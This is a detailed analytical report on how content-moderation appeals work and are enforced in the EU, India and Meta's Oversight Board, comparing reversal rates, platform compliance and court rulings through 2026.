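The reversal rate among reviewed cases rose from 59% to 74%. The Centre started taking disputes about scams in December 2025, and reviewers found a breach of the rules in 86% of more than 1,000 cases in which platforms had left a reported scam online. Scams account for only about 3 points of the rise, since the rate without them would still be about 71%. The rest must come from changes in the other disputes, stricter reviewers or worse decisions by the platforms, and the overall rate isn't enough to tell which. Because the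 two reports share six months, the rate in the newer cases must have risen by more than 15 points.

One scam was a YouTube video about cryptocurrency that urged viewers to copy malicious code from ChatGPT. Other dispute settlement bodies will probably receive more disputes of this kind too. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), certified in Ireland, opened on 8 September and decides complaints about illegal content, including deepfakes and privacy breaches.

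### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

The Centre has little data on whether platforms carry out its non-binding rulings, but User Rights, a body in Berlin, asks platforms about every case in a standard way. User Rights' *Article 21 of the DSA in Practice* reports that the body received 8,749 cases in 2025, from all 27 member states, about TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, LinkedIn and Pinterest. The body declared 4,281 of them inadmissible, about half because the dispute fell outside Article 21.

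*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the record of User Rights with those of four other dispute settlement bodies. Two of the five authors work for User Rights and three for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice to platforms. Both organisations stand to gain if platforms take dispute settlement more seriously. The implementation figures come from User Rights' own records, but outsiders can check them against the rates that platforms publish under Article 24 of the DSA.

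User Rights rejected the platform's decision in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of those that involved a substantive legal review. Missing material accounts for much of the difference, as it does in Dublin. In disputes over restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to supply the material, 66% of rulings rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the complainant.

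Eder and colleagues give two measures of case outcomes. The effectiveness rate counts every case in which the platform ended up handling the content as User Rights thought it should. It was 64.9% overall, almost 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. This measure is broader than an implementation rate because it includes cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, which left nothing to carry out, and cases where the platform reversed itself before any ruling. The success rate counts only cases in which the complainant got the post restored or removed as requested. It was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta.

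If both measures cover the same cases, subtracting one from the other gives the share in which User Rights confirmed the platform's decision, about 21% at TikTok. In the other 79%, either User Rights or TikTok accepted the complainant's claim, and 69 of every 79 of these complainants (87%) got what they asked for. The same calculation for Meta gives about 7%.

Meta seems to do much better in the Centre's early figures, and TikTok worse. By August 2025 the Centre had reversed about 1,000 of Meta's decisions and 165 of TikTok's. Meta had carried out roughly 100 of these reversals, about a tenth, which was around half of those it had responded to. TikTok had responded to 20 and carried out 10, or 6% of its total. Most rulings got no response, but the Centre had issued more than half of them in August itself, which left the companies little time to act.

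Even so, TikTok surprisingly complied with almost everything in Berlin and almost nothing in Dublin. Procedure may explain some of the difference. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the platform the complainant's explanation and invites it to reconsider. Platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. The rate was more than half for one platform and around 2% for another. A company may find it easier to correct a mistake quietly than to accept a ruling against it, and User Rights can then count the case as a success.

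Platforms also fail to comply with rulings that aren't defaults. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 rulings on disputes from the three anti-hate groups, all made after reviewing the posts, and knows of only a handful that a platform carried out. In March 2026 International Media Support, a media development organisation, disputed a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to fake a newsreader's words about Russian missiles. Reviewers found that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April.

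### Hungary, Austria and Slovakia

Smaller bodies report similar problems, but with much less data. Eder and colleagues read AI translations of the Hungarian and Austrian reports, so they may have missed fine distinctions.

Hungary's Online Platform Vitarendező Tanács is a statutory body that works only in Hungarian and charges a nominal fee. It most often recommended restoring the content or account or lifting the restriction. It rejected disputes from people who lost their accounts to hackers, because it could identify no separate platform decision to challenge. The special interface it set up to exchange cases with the platform that dominates its caseload had technical problems throughout 2025.

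RTR, the Austrian body, says that a complicated process for setting up contact with platforms hampered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. It does not publish how many final decisions it made, so there is no reversal rate to compare with those of other bodies.

The Central European Appeals Hub (CEAH), certified in Slovakia, concluded 165 proceedings. In 16 of them (about 10%), the platform corrected its decision early on. The CEAH complained that some platforms sent only brief, standardised or abstract submissions, which weakened the factual basis for its rulings. It also struggled to find out whether platforms acted on those rulings.

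### The platforms' reasons

YouTube, citing privacy, sent the Centre no content during the first reporting period, and the Centre ruled on only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube. Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025) reports a spokesperson's statement that the Centre "has not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing user data, and that YouTube would need an agreement that complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The concern is real, since reviewing a comment can mean seeing a whole thread of other people's posts. YouTube and the Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first material. YouTube still maintains that comments fall outside the Digital Services Act, and the Centre disagrees.

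Meta's main objection concerns scope. The ODS Network, an association of ten certified bodies, reproduces some standard refusals in its position paper *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026). In one, the platform says it acted on the user's behaviour, not on information the user had posted, so no dispute exists under Article 21. The network doesn't name the platform, but it responds that Meta has no policy with the name cited in the refusal. Another refusal makes the same argument about an account the platform disabled for impersonation.

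The legal disagreement is about the scope of Article 20, which covers decisions taken because "the information provided by the recipients" is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. The bodies accept that some measures fall outside this, such as action against phishing, logins from blocked devices, and networks of fake accounts that inflate engagement without posting anything prohibited. But when a platform suspends someone after several strikes, each strike rests on a post. An impersonator also deceives people through a profile name, a picture and posts, all of which are information. Article 20 seems to support the bodies, since it requires a platform to reverse a measure when the user's conduct did not warrant it. That duty would be odd if users could never complain about measures against their conduct.

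The bodies say the behaviour argument has already shut out thousands of cases. But if Meta's reading is right, many default decisions against it concern cases that did not belong in the system, and its low implementation rate partly reflects a legal position rather than a refusal to correct mistakes. The stock replies don't identify the post, the rule or the evidence, so it is impossible to tell whether those cases belonged.

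Platforms also refuse to take part in disputes on other grounds. One removed a post about an election candidate on 26 November, five days before the vote, restored it on 3 December, and then refused because the restriction had expired. Some argue that there is nothing to dispute about an Instagram story that would have vanished after 24 hours anyway. If regulators accepted these arguments, a platform could escape external review by keeping its restrictions short. Platforms also claim that account data places the user outside Europe, or that the original report was too vague, even when the user had completed every field in the platform's own form.

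### Talks on a common practice

Platforms, dispute settlement bodies, national regulators and the Commission have been negotiating best practices during 2026. The bodies have drafted a table of what the platform should send for each type of case, meant to cover at least 80% of disputes, and are discussing it with the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry association. For a reported comment, the bodies want the whole thread and the video it appeared under. They also want platforms to keep the records of a permanent suspension for at least 360 days, so that the evidence still exists if a user complains internally first.

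On 13 November 2026 the European Commission published an external study, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*. The study found that the mechanism is operational but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, consistent procedures, compatible systems and good-faith cooperation. It identified problems in five areas: which decisions are eligible, how platforms and bodies exchange information, how platforms tell users about the option, fees, and implementation. It does not assess whether any platform has complied with the law. The Commission also held a workshop on Article 21 with the largest platforms and national regulators on 20 October.

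The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that on 4 December the Commission invited evidence for its evaluation of the whole Digital Services Act, which will cover dispute settlement. No regulator has yet published a ruling that settles the argument over behaviour.

Telling users about dispute settlement should be the easiest problem to solve. The Centre found in August 2025 that TikTok mentioned it in small grey text at the bottom of one screen, while Facebook and Instagram had dedicated pages and gave users a reference number that Meta could use to find the case. Facebook and Instagram account for 82% of the Centre's eligible disputes, probably more because of these pages and reference numbers than because of the quality of Meta's moderation. But HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people attacked online, found that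 missing reference numbers and incomplete feedback made it nearly impossible for users to follow up on decisions. It also found that out-of-court settlement often falls short in practice.

### Did bad actors flood the system?

While the Act was still a proposal, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, argued in *DSA*, a post on its Project DISCO policy blog, that bad actors could take every removal to arbitration at a company's expense and slow the process for honest users. The CCIA wanted users to go through the platform's own complaint system first. It also objected to making the rulings binding, a requirement the final law dropped.

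Dispute volume has been low so far. The Centre and User Rights together received about 33,000 disputes in a year. Platforms that disclosed outcomes rejected about 27.6 million internal complaints in the second half of 2025 alone, or roughly 840 for each dispute. Nearly half the disputes were ineligible, and the Centre's staff screen those out before contacting the platform.

Most of the cases that reviewers examined were well founded, including those filed in bulk. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, the non-profit Vigilia Tech disputed hundreds of racist Instagram posts, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The CCIA feared this sort of mass filing, but reviewers ruled against Meta in all 20 of the cases they had examined by the time of the Centre's report.

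Abuse of the dispute system could be going undetected in suspension cases. Reviewers saw the posts in only a few of these cases, and upheld the platform in about two-thirds of them. Scammers who lost their accounts could be among the thousands of users who won by default, though they would have gained little, because platforms carry out so few of those rulings. Platforms could test the CCIA's forecast of abuse by giving reviewers the posts.

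The forecast could still come true as numbers grow. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the way platforms now pay for cases rewards quantity over quality, and they want empirical research on it soon. The bodies also see a weakness in bulk filing. Organisations with official trusted flagger status, whose reports platforms must prioritise, can lose that status if the quality of their reports drops. The ODS Network acknowledges that the Act has no such check on organisations that file disputes on behalf of users.

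## Official counts, test appeals and court rulings in India

Platforms must obey the orders of India's Grievance Appellate Committees, while in Europe they need not follow the decisions of dispute settlement bodies. The Indian government has released little about the committees' work beyond running totals, whereas Appeals Centre Europe breaks its rulings down by platform, type of decision and outcome. Most of what outsiders know about individual appeals in India comes from a legal organisation that filed some for its clients, and from users who went to the Delhi High Court when their own appeals stalled.

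### The running totals

The committees have taken appeals since 1 March 2023. The earliest total in the table comes from *Grievance Redressal by Social Media Intermediaries* (2024), a written answer to the upper house of parliament by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The second comes from a ministry release that appears in India Bureaucracy's *Grievance Appellate Committee workshop organised by MeitY to enhance grievance redressal framework* (2025). The other two come from *The Grievance Appellate Committee*, the first of three posts on the subject by the Software Freedom Law Center, India (SFLC.in), which gives legal help to internet users.

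| Date | Appeals received | Disposed of | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2024 | 1,065 | 937 | 128 |
| 8 January 2025 | 2,322 | 2,081 | 241 |
| September 2025 | 5,276 | 5,087 | 189 |
| 26 November 2025 | 5,989 | 5,815 | 174 |

The last total is a year old. Until then the caseload grew quickly, from about 67 appeals a month in the first 16 months to 200 a month in the second half of 2024 and 350 a month between January and November 2025. In January 2025 the ministry said the committees had averaged over 300 appeals a month in their second year, which is too high. Even if that year began as late as March 2024, ten months at that rate would have meant more than 3,000 appeals, but the committees had received only 2,322 since they opened.

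The committees have kept up with their appeals. If about 200 appeals are open at any time and 350 arrive every month, the average appeal stays open for 200/350 of a month, or about 17 days, well within the 30-day target. But this average includes appeals that the committees closed quickly on technicalities.

### "Disposed of" is not "relief granted"

An appeal counts as disposed of once a committee has closed it, whatever the reason. The committee may have ordered the platform to restore an account, agreed with the platform, or closed the file because the user had not gone to the grievance officer first or the subject fell outside the committee's remit.

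Only the January 2025 release gives the number of appeals in which users received relief. By then the committees had provided relief in 980 appeals through 1,214 orders. That is 47% of the 2,081 appeals they had resolved, but it is not a reversal rate, because the number that a committee examined is unknown. If a quarter were not examined, for example, the committees sided with the user in 63% of the rest. The 980 may also exclude cases where the platform gave in before the committee ruled. Unless some orders closed several appeals, at least 867 appeals ended without an order.

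The committees closed another 3,734 appeals between that release and 26 November 2025, but the later totals don't include outcomes. If none of those users got relief, the overall share who did would be 17%, and if all of them got it, the share would be 81%. Either way, the committees disposed of 97% of the appeals they received.

One dispute can also be counted several times in the totals. In *T.V. Today Network Limited And Anr. vs Union Of India And Ors* (2024), the Delhi High Court described three appeals over one Instagram account. Meta disabled @bazaarindia, which belonged to the broadcaster TV Today, on 15 March 2024 and rejected TV Today's internal complaint on 27 March. TV Today appealed to the committees on 5 April. A committee rejected the appeal on 15 April because TV Today had not gone to Meta's grievance officer first.

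TV Today wrote to the officer on 16 April, received a two-line email the next day, took it for a rejection and appealed again. At the end of April Meta's lawyer told the court that the email was an automated acknowledgement. The second appeal was therefore void, because the officer had not yet made a decision. Once the case was in court, the officer decided within a day. Meta refused to restore the account because of four reports that it had infringed other people's intellectual property. On 1 May the judges gave TV Today a day to file a third appeal and asked the committee to decide it within a week if possible. They blamed the automated reply for "needless rounds of appeal", and Meta's lawyer said the company would change the wording.

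By then, two of TV Today's appeals were closed or void, and no one outside Meta had considered whether the company should have disabled the account.

The case also raises doubt about the totals. TV Today's second appeal, from April 2024, was numbered 1197/2024, yet the ministry told parliament that the committees had received only 1,065 appeals by the end of June. The portal may assign numbers to forms that users never finish, or the ministry may leave out appeals that fail an initial check. If it leaves them out, more people tried to appeal than the totals include, and a smaller share of them got relief.

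### The flood that did not come

When the government created the committees in October 2022, critics expected more appeals than the committees could handle. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, noted that one popular platform had reported about 4.7 million user complaints for September 2022. The lawyer Vrinda Bhandari wrote in The India Forum's *Regulating Information Technology Intermediaries* (2022) that if 1% of those users appealed, the committees would receive nearly 50,000 appeals a month from that platform alone. She doubted that they could judge so many fairly.

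The government also expected a rush. The people SFLC.in interviewed said it therefore made users verify their identity through Aadhaar, the national biometric ID system.

In 2025 users of all platforms together filed about 350 appeals a month, less than 1% of the number predicted in the warning. The predicted monthly number was almost eight times the total the committees received in their first 33 months.

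The prediction probably started from the wrong number, since most of those 4.7 million complaints were presumably ordinary reports about other people's posts, which users make in a few taps and rarely follow up. Facebook's grievance channel in India received 646 complaints in one month of 2021, and 1% of that is about six. Users must complain to a grievance officer before they can appeal to the committees, so the committees' caseload depends first on how many people know the officer exists.

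Even so, 350 a month is low compared with other Indian complaint systems. The central government's general portal for complaints about public services, from banking to labour, received 220,909 complaints and 19,778 appeals in July 2026 (Press Information Bureau, 2026). The portal received more than three times as many appeals in that month as the committees had received in total by November 2025. The two portals handle very different problems, but the comparison suggests that Indians will use an online appeal if they know about it and think it worthwhile.

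SFLC.in's interviewees suggested that people may not know about the committees, may find the process slow, or may have fewer problems with platforms than the government expected. Officials favor the first explanation. Bhuvnesh Kumar, an additional secretary at the ministry, attributed the rise in appeals mainly to public awareness.

Lack of awareness can't fully explain the low number of appeals. By January 2025 around 10,000 people had registered on the committees' portal, but users had filed only 2,322 appeals. More than three-quarters of those who registered had therefore not appealed, even though they had found the committees and proved their identity. Some may have learned only after registering that they had to write to a grievance officer first, and others may have recovered their accounts.

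### Free, fast and binding

The government defends the committees on the grounds that users previously had little recourse. Platforms were deleting accounts and ignoring the owners, who had to sue. NDTV reported that in December 2022 the government told a High Court hearing petitions over suspended accounts that it had changed the IT Rules to create appellate panels for such grievances. One of SFLC.in's interviewees said grievance officers had also been slow to remove harmful content.

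Appeals are free for users and handled entirely online, which gives the spice seller in Pune a real advantage over going to court. The 2025 totals support the claim that the process is fast, at least on average. SFLC.in, which often criticises the government's handling of online speech, also praises the committees for resolving appeals quickly and making them easy to file.

The evidence that platforms obey the orders is weaker. In January 2025 the ministry listed "active compliance" by platforms among the committees' achievements, but one of SFLC.in's interviewees said that platforms do not honour the orders. SFLC.in does not name its interviewees or say how many there were. Neither the ministry nor the interviewee gave a figure, so the implementation rate is unknown. It should be possible to calculate the rate, because Rule 3A(7) requires platforms to report their compliance on their own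 websites.

The interviewees also complained that the committees are under-used and quite expensive for the government to run, and said that the three existing panels are enough for now. The cost per appeal would fall if the number of appeals rose.

### Four test appeals

SFLC.in has also tried the committees for itself, filing four appeals on behalf of users.

| Platform | What the platform did | What happened after the appeal |
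|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Took down a channel over copyright strikes | YouTube restored the channel |
| WhatsApp | Blocked an account without giving a reason | WhatsApp restored the account; SFLC.in received no decision |
| Google | Blocked an account over YouTube content that the client had not made | The committee rejected the appeal |
| Google | The same block | The committee rejected a second appeal |

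The second part of SFLC.in's *The Grievance Appellate Committee* describes the YouTube case in detail. On 22 March 2025, the channel of a YouTuber it calls SH received six copyright strikes at once. YouTube did not identify the material at issue. SH filed a counter-notification, the formal reply an uploader uses to contest a copyright claim. YouTube first told him that he did not seem to have the rights to the material, but its support staff later said the real problem was an incomplete postal address. When he tried to send the full address, the system blocked him because it had already reviewed his case.

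YouTube terminated the channel. SFLC.in contacted the company by email and social media, and a complaint went to the grievance officer, but neither worked. On 20 June SFLC.in filed the appeal. Four days later, SH got back his channel and the advertising income he had already earned, and the strikes were removed.

SFLC.in credits the committee with the result, but it reports no order or hearing, and YouTube probably reversed its decision when it learned of the appeal. The reversal came within four days, after three months of failed attempts, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. An appeal to a government body gives a company a reason to have someone read the file. In SH's case, that person would have seen that the rejection was based on a missing line in an address. User Rights, in Berlin, gets a similar effect by inviting platforms to reconsider before it rules.

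The people SFLC.in spoke to said that platforms usually restore the channel or content within 15 days, "with or without an accompanying order". This is quick and cheap redress for the user who appeals, but it does little for anyone else, because YouTube can reverse one termination without fixing a form that won't accept a corrected address. SH had also asked for the grounds of the copyright claims and compensation for lost income, but SFLC.in does not report that he received either.

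The Google appeals failed for reasons that had little to do with the client's conduct. The first named Gmail as the company at fault, and the committee replied that Gmail was a service provider, not an intermediary. This is hard to reconcile with the IT Rules, since an email provider also stores and transmits other people's material. SFLC.in filed again, and the committee answered that the complaint was outside its purview and recommended "appropriate channels". Yet the committees accept other cases about blocked accounts, which Rule 3(2) covers.

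Four appeals are too few to estimate a success rate, and two of them concerned the same account. Lawyers also prepared the appeals, and a user without a lawyer might not have thought to cite Rule 3(2) in the box for legal provisions or known to try again after the first rejection.

SFLC.in has since turned to content that platforms leave up. It has filed appeals over violent material, and the third post in the series, *The Grievance Appellate Committee* (Saumya, 2026), discusses using the committees against hate speech.

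SFLC.in remains worried about the platforms' first decisions. Its *Joint Representation Demanding Accountability and Transparency in Content Restrictions in India* reports a growing number of takedowns and account restrictions, with unclear reasons and little access to meaningful human review. The group addressed the letters to Meta, X and the ministry, and invites others to sign.

### Orders that outsiders cannot read

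SFLC.in could not find out whether the committee's view of Gmail was settled or a one-off mistake, because the committees do not publish their orders. It had asked the ministry for the orders and a list of the platforms that users had appealed against under the Right to Information Act, India's freedom of information law. The ministry's Cyber Laws Division replied that it did not maintain the orders, the list, or a count of the social media accounts the ministry had blocked.

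SFLC.in also asked why the orders were not public, whether anyone periodically reviewed the committees' appeals, and whether the ministry was studying the gap between blocked accounts and appeals. The official replied that the records contained no such information and that the Act does not require officials to create it. The official referred SFLC.in to the committees' website for the number of appeals. SFLC.in challenged the reply, received nothing more useful, and filed a second appeal, which was pending when it published its findings.

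Each appellant can log in and read their own order, so the orders exist. The division's answer means only that the division does not keep them. The committees' portal presumably does. An interviewee told SFLC.in that the committees should publish policy-level decisions after removing personal data.

A few orders become known through the press. In December 2023 Bar & Bench reported that a committee had ordered Meta to remove a fake interview of Karan Thapar, a well-known television journalist, from Facebook. Cases that attract reporters are unlikely to be typical.

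Without the orders, outsiders cannot calculate a reversal rate for each platform or check whether two committees treat similar suspensions alike, and users preparing an appeal have no past decisions to cite. The Indian government could look for patterns in almost 6,000 appeals, as Appeals Centre Europe did with its Slovak cases, but it has told SFLC.in that it has no record of any periodic review.

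### Sent to the committees by the court

Users who distrust the committees have often gone straight to the Delhi High Court. Article 226 of the constitution lets High Courts issue writs, orders that mainly compel public bodies to do their duty. A court will usually refuse a writ if the petitioner has another adequate remedy. In *Ravinder v. Union of India*, in January 2025, the Delhi High Court ruled that an appeal to the committees is an adequate remedy.

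The Delhi High Court's *Reepak Kansal versus Union of India and Ors* (2026) applied that decision on 30 March to three lawyers whom WhatsApp had banned. WhatsApp told the court it had lifted the bans. The lawyers replied that they could send messages again but could not access their old data. Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav accepted that WhatsApp might not have fully resolved their grievance, but sent them to the grievance officer and then, if necessary, to a committee. He treated 30 days as the committee's deadline, although that target is not binding.

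The committees' lack of published results matters more after these rulings, because a user who wants to show that the committees don't work needs evidence of how they treat appeals in general, and only the government has it.

### Late decisions

On 5 July 2026 Instagram permanently disabled the Delhi account of the Students' Federation of India (SFI), the student wing of the Communist Party of India (Marxist). The account dated from 2018 and had about 13,000 followers. Instagram said the account "may be associated with another account that has gone against our rules" but did not identify the other account, so the students had nothing specific to rebut.

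They complained to Instagram on 7 July and to Meta's grievance officer on 9 July, and got no response. They appealed to a committee on 12 August, though the rules would have allowed an appeal from about 16 July. If they were following the advice on the committees' home page to wait 30 days, it delayed their appeal by nearly four weeks.

The committee had not decided the appeal by 24 September, 43 days after it was filed. Jha reported in *Delhi High Court asks Centre to decide SFI's plea* that Justice Amit Mahajan closed the students' petition that day and said he expected a decision in three weeks. The students' lawyer, Apar Gupta, told the court that it had ended similar cases by giving the government another four weeks.

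Another user, Sarthak Bhagat, appealed to a committee on 11 September after Instagram disabled his accounts without notice or specific reasons. He told the court that his appeal was still pending after more than 30 days.

These delays are hard to reconcile with an average of about 17 days in 2025. The committees may have slowed down in 2026, or they may decide easy cases in days and leave difficult ones for months. Court cases can't show which explanation is right, because users whose appeals go well have no reason to sue.

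People who want content removed have used the court in the same way. The advocate Amita Sachdeva appealed to a committee over a video about Hindus and beef by the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee. She considered the video defamatory and hurtful to religious feelings. According to IANS's *Delhi HC asks GAC to decide plea against Dhruv Rathee's YouTube video* (2026), the court on 3 July gave the committee 15 days to decide and warned that it would take any disregard of the order seriously. The government's lawyer argued that the video was divisive and that Google should have taken it down, although the government-appointed committee had not yet ruled. Bhandari pointed out in 2022 that the rules give the person who posted the content no right to a hearing before the committee.

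Both petitioners had to go to court to get a date by which they could expect a decision, so the free procedure cost them money.

### An appeal that Meta's silence had ended

The committee closed Prakash Kumar Singh's appeal without considering its merits because Meta had not supplied the information the committee needed. On 9 October 2026, in *Prakash Kumar Singh v. Union of India*, the court restored the appeal and held that a committee cannot dispose of a user's appeal merely because the platform has not provided information (Thapliyal, 2026, *GAC Can't Reject Account Suspension Appeals Due to Lack of Information*). *Hijacked, Then Terminated* (Bansal, 2026) opens with the ruling and describes how the IT Rules fail the owner of a stolen YouTube channel.

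Before this ruling, a platform that sent nothing to the committee in Delhi could win by default. Platforms had a strong reason to stay silent, because an order from the committee would have bound them. The number of the 5,815 closed appeals that platforms won by default is unknown, but if it is large, the 47% relief figure understates how often users had a good case. In Dublin, a platform that sends nothing loses by default, though it can ignore the result.

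A committee that can't close such an appeal has to get the material from the platform, decide on the user's evidence alone, or find for the user by default, as the European bodies do. Rule 3A does not expressly let it demand documents, but because its orders bind platforms, it could arguably order one to hand over the evidence. Ruling for users by default would also benefit scammers, and in India the platform would have to restore the accounts.

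The ruling should help the spice seller in Pune. The committee could no longer close her appeal solely because Meta did not provide the photographs its software flagged.

### Suing the platform instead

On 27 October the court ruled on Bhagat's petition. Justice Mahajan held that a user cannot bring a writ petition against Meta over a disabled Instagram account, because the company performs no public function. According to Jha's *Instagram account block by Meta has to be challenged*, the judge reasoned that Instagram plays a large role in public debate but is still a private service that Meta has no legal duty to offer. A user who wants to challenge a block in court has to bring a civil suit.

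The judge also declined to direct the government to make Meta comply with the IT Act and the rules. Bhagat did not yet have a committee order. A user who had won an order that Meta then ignored would have a stronger claim, because Rule 3A(7) requires compliance.

Courts can still issue writs against the committees, which are public bodies. The students, Sachdeva and Singh all obtained some relief by asking the court to make a committee do its job. But a writ of that kind can only send the case back to the committee, with a deadline or with the file reopened.

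A civil suit costs more but puts the dispute with the platform directly before a judge. On 17 August 2026, in a suit by the stock market adviser Aakanksha Gupta, Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani ordered Meta to put on record the material it had relied on in disabling her Instagram account (Prasad, 2026, *Delhi High Court Directs Meta To Disclose Material*). The committee lacked this kind of information in Singh's case.

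## Published decisions and follow-up data from Meta's Oversight Board

India's committees had closed 5,815 appeals by November 2025 without publishing the orders. Meta's Oversight Board decides only a few dozen cases a year, but it publishes every decision with its reasons. It also tracks what Meta does afterwards, so outsiders can check the Board's reasoning and its influence on Meta.

### One appeal in ten thousand

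The Oversight Board received 558,235 cases in 2024, all but eight of them from users, and issued 65 decisions, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2026). That is one decision for roughly every 8,600 appeals. The Board heard a slightly larger share of users than that, because a single decision can cover several posts. The share was still far below 1%, which would be about 5,600 cases.

The share of appeals the Board has heard since 2020 is no higher. Users filed around 524,000 appeals between October 2020 and June 2021, according to a news report, *Facebook oversight board cross check moderation transparency report* (2021). The 2024 total was 33% higher than the year before, which puts 2023 at about 420,000. Together, the 2020–21 period, 2023 and 2024 account for 1.5 million appeals. The Board had decided 74 cases by December 2023, according to *Burden of Proof*, a paper by Shiffman, Miller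 and colleagues on the Board's data team. With the 65 decisions from 2024, the total is about 140. The Board has therefore heard at most about one appeal in 10,000, and the true share must be lower because the 1.5 million leaves out July 2021 to December 2022.

Most people who dispute Meta's decisions never reach the Board. In February 2024, Meta received more than 7 million appeals from people whose posts it had removed as hate speech, about twelve times as many as the Board received on all subjects in all of 2024.

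The appeals also come disproportionately from rich countries. The United States and Canada accounted for 33% of them in 2024, Central and South Asia for 7% and Sub-Saharan Africa for 3%. The Board said in 2021 that it had reason to think users in Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East had more problems with Facebook than users elsewhere.

### When Meta changes its mind

Of the 65 decisions in 2024, 31 were summary decisions, in which Meta had reversed itself after the Board selected the post. Meta therefore conceded at least 48% of the cases. The full reversal rate was higher, but the annual report does not divide the other 34 decisions into upheld and overturned. Even the full rate would be a poor guide to Meta's error rate, because the Board deliberately picks difficult and important cases.

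Users can appeal to the Board only after exhausting Meta's internal complaints process, so in each of the 31 concessions that process had ended without correcting a decision Meta later recognised as wrong. In a 2026 example listed by the Oversight Board, Instagram had removed an educational video about the anatomy of the vulva. Meta restored it with a warning screen after the Board raised the user's appeal, but before the Board had ruled. YouTube likewise reversed its decision in India four days after SFLC.in appealed to the government's committee, before the committee had ruled.

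*From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, reports that Meta has also kept its promise to carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts. By contrast, fewer than 7% of the people who took Meta to User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, got a post restored or removed as they had asked. The Board's rulings bind Meta and cover dozens of posts a year, while the European dispute settlement bodies issue thousands of rulings that Meta may ignore.

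### From one post to a rule

A single case can matter to many users because Meta's software can repeat one mistake across many posts. When a human reviewer finds that an image breaks the rules, Meta can add it to a bank, and software then removes every copy it recognises, whoever posts it. In 2022 the Board reviewed the removal of a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to such a bank, so restoring one user's post would have left the other copies down.

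The Board therefore asked Meta to recheck any banked image when users often won appeals against its removal, and to take the image out of the bank quickly if it broke no rule. Meta set up a team to manage the banks and a system that detects sudden spikes in mistaken removals. This is systemic review that starts from individual complaints. Meta can use successful appeals to find errors in the bank, and correcting them also helps people who never appealed.

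Requests like this one are recommendations, which the Board attaches to its standard decisions. It made 48 in 2024. Meta responds publicly and can agree to implement a recommendation fully or partly, study whether it is feasible, say it already does the work, or decline.

Some of the Board's early recommendations did not work as intended because they were vague. After a 2021 case about a claimed COVID-19 cure, the Board asked Meta for a transparency report on how it had enforced all its rules during the pandemic. Meta replied that it would look for ways to communicate its efforts against COVID-19 misinformation, which was a different subject. Since then the Board has limited each recommendation to one change, discussed its intent with Meta and stated in advance what would count as implementation.

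### What "implemented" means

Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by 31 December 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). This figure counts replies, including refusals.

In its five-year review, the Board says that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. The Board's own August 2025 table, in the annual report, does not support that wording.

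| The Board's assessment, 18 August 2025 | Recommendations | Share of all 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done the work or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 12 | 4% |
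| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
| Meta left out or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

One can get near 75% only by adding the first four rows, which total 243 recommendations, or 77%. The annual report gives 74% for the same group, which it describes more carefully as recommendations that are implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, work it already does. Published information confirms full or partial implementation of 107 recommendations, or 34%, an improvement on December 2023, when Shiffman and colleagues put the figure at 27%.

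A committee of Board members makes these judgments using public information and internal Meta data, according to the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*. Meta controls most of the evidence. Shiffman and colleagues report that Meta often hesitates to share data for privacy and security reasons and sometimes doesn't collect the data the Board wants. Meta may therefore have carried out some of the recommendations that lack proof but never documented it, so 34% is a minimum.

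Missing evidence matters most for recommendations about enforcement. Over half of the recommendations that the data team could confirm were changes to Meta's written rules, which can be confirmed by reading the new text. Nearly half of the recommendations still in progress concerned how Meta applies its rules, including how it detects posts and handles appeals. The Board needs Meta's internal figures to confirm those changes.

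Meta applies a looser standard than the Board for when a recommendation is complete. When Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for searching public posts, the Board asked it to give former users access to the replacement within three weeks of applying. The Board would consider this done when Meta shared a list of those users showing that at least 75% had received access on time. In the appendix to its report for late 2025, Meta declined to share the list, citing privacy. It pointed instead to a new application portal and marked the recommendation "Complete". It also marked as complete a request for counts of account restrictions by region and country, citing reports that cover only the EU.

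### An Iranian slogan

During the 2022 protests in Iran, people posted the slogan "marg bar Khamenei". It literally calls for the death of Ali Khamenei, the country's supreme leader at the time, and Meta had removed it as a threat. In a decision published in early 2023, the Board found that protesters were using it to mean "down with Khamenei".

The Board recommended that Meta tell its reviewers to allow the slogan in the context of the protests, and that it reverse the strikes and restrictions imposed on people for using it. A strike is a mark against an account, and enough of them lead to a ban. Meta agreed to both, according to *empowering political speech during protests*, a copy of the company's own account of the case. The second measure is unusual because it helped people the old rule had already harmed, while most recommendations only change a rule for the future.

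The Board's team used CrowdTangle to compare the number of posts with the slogan before and after the change. On Instagram, the number rose by 29% across the same set of pages, groups and accounts.

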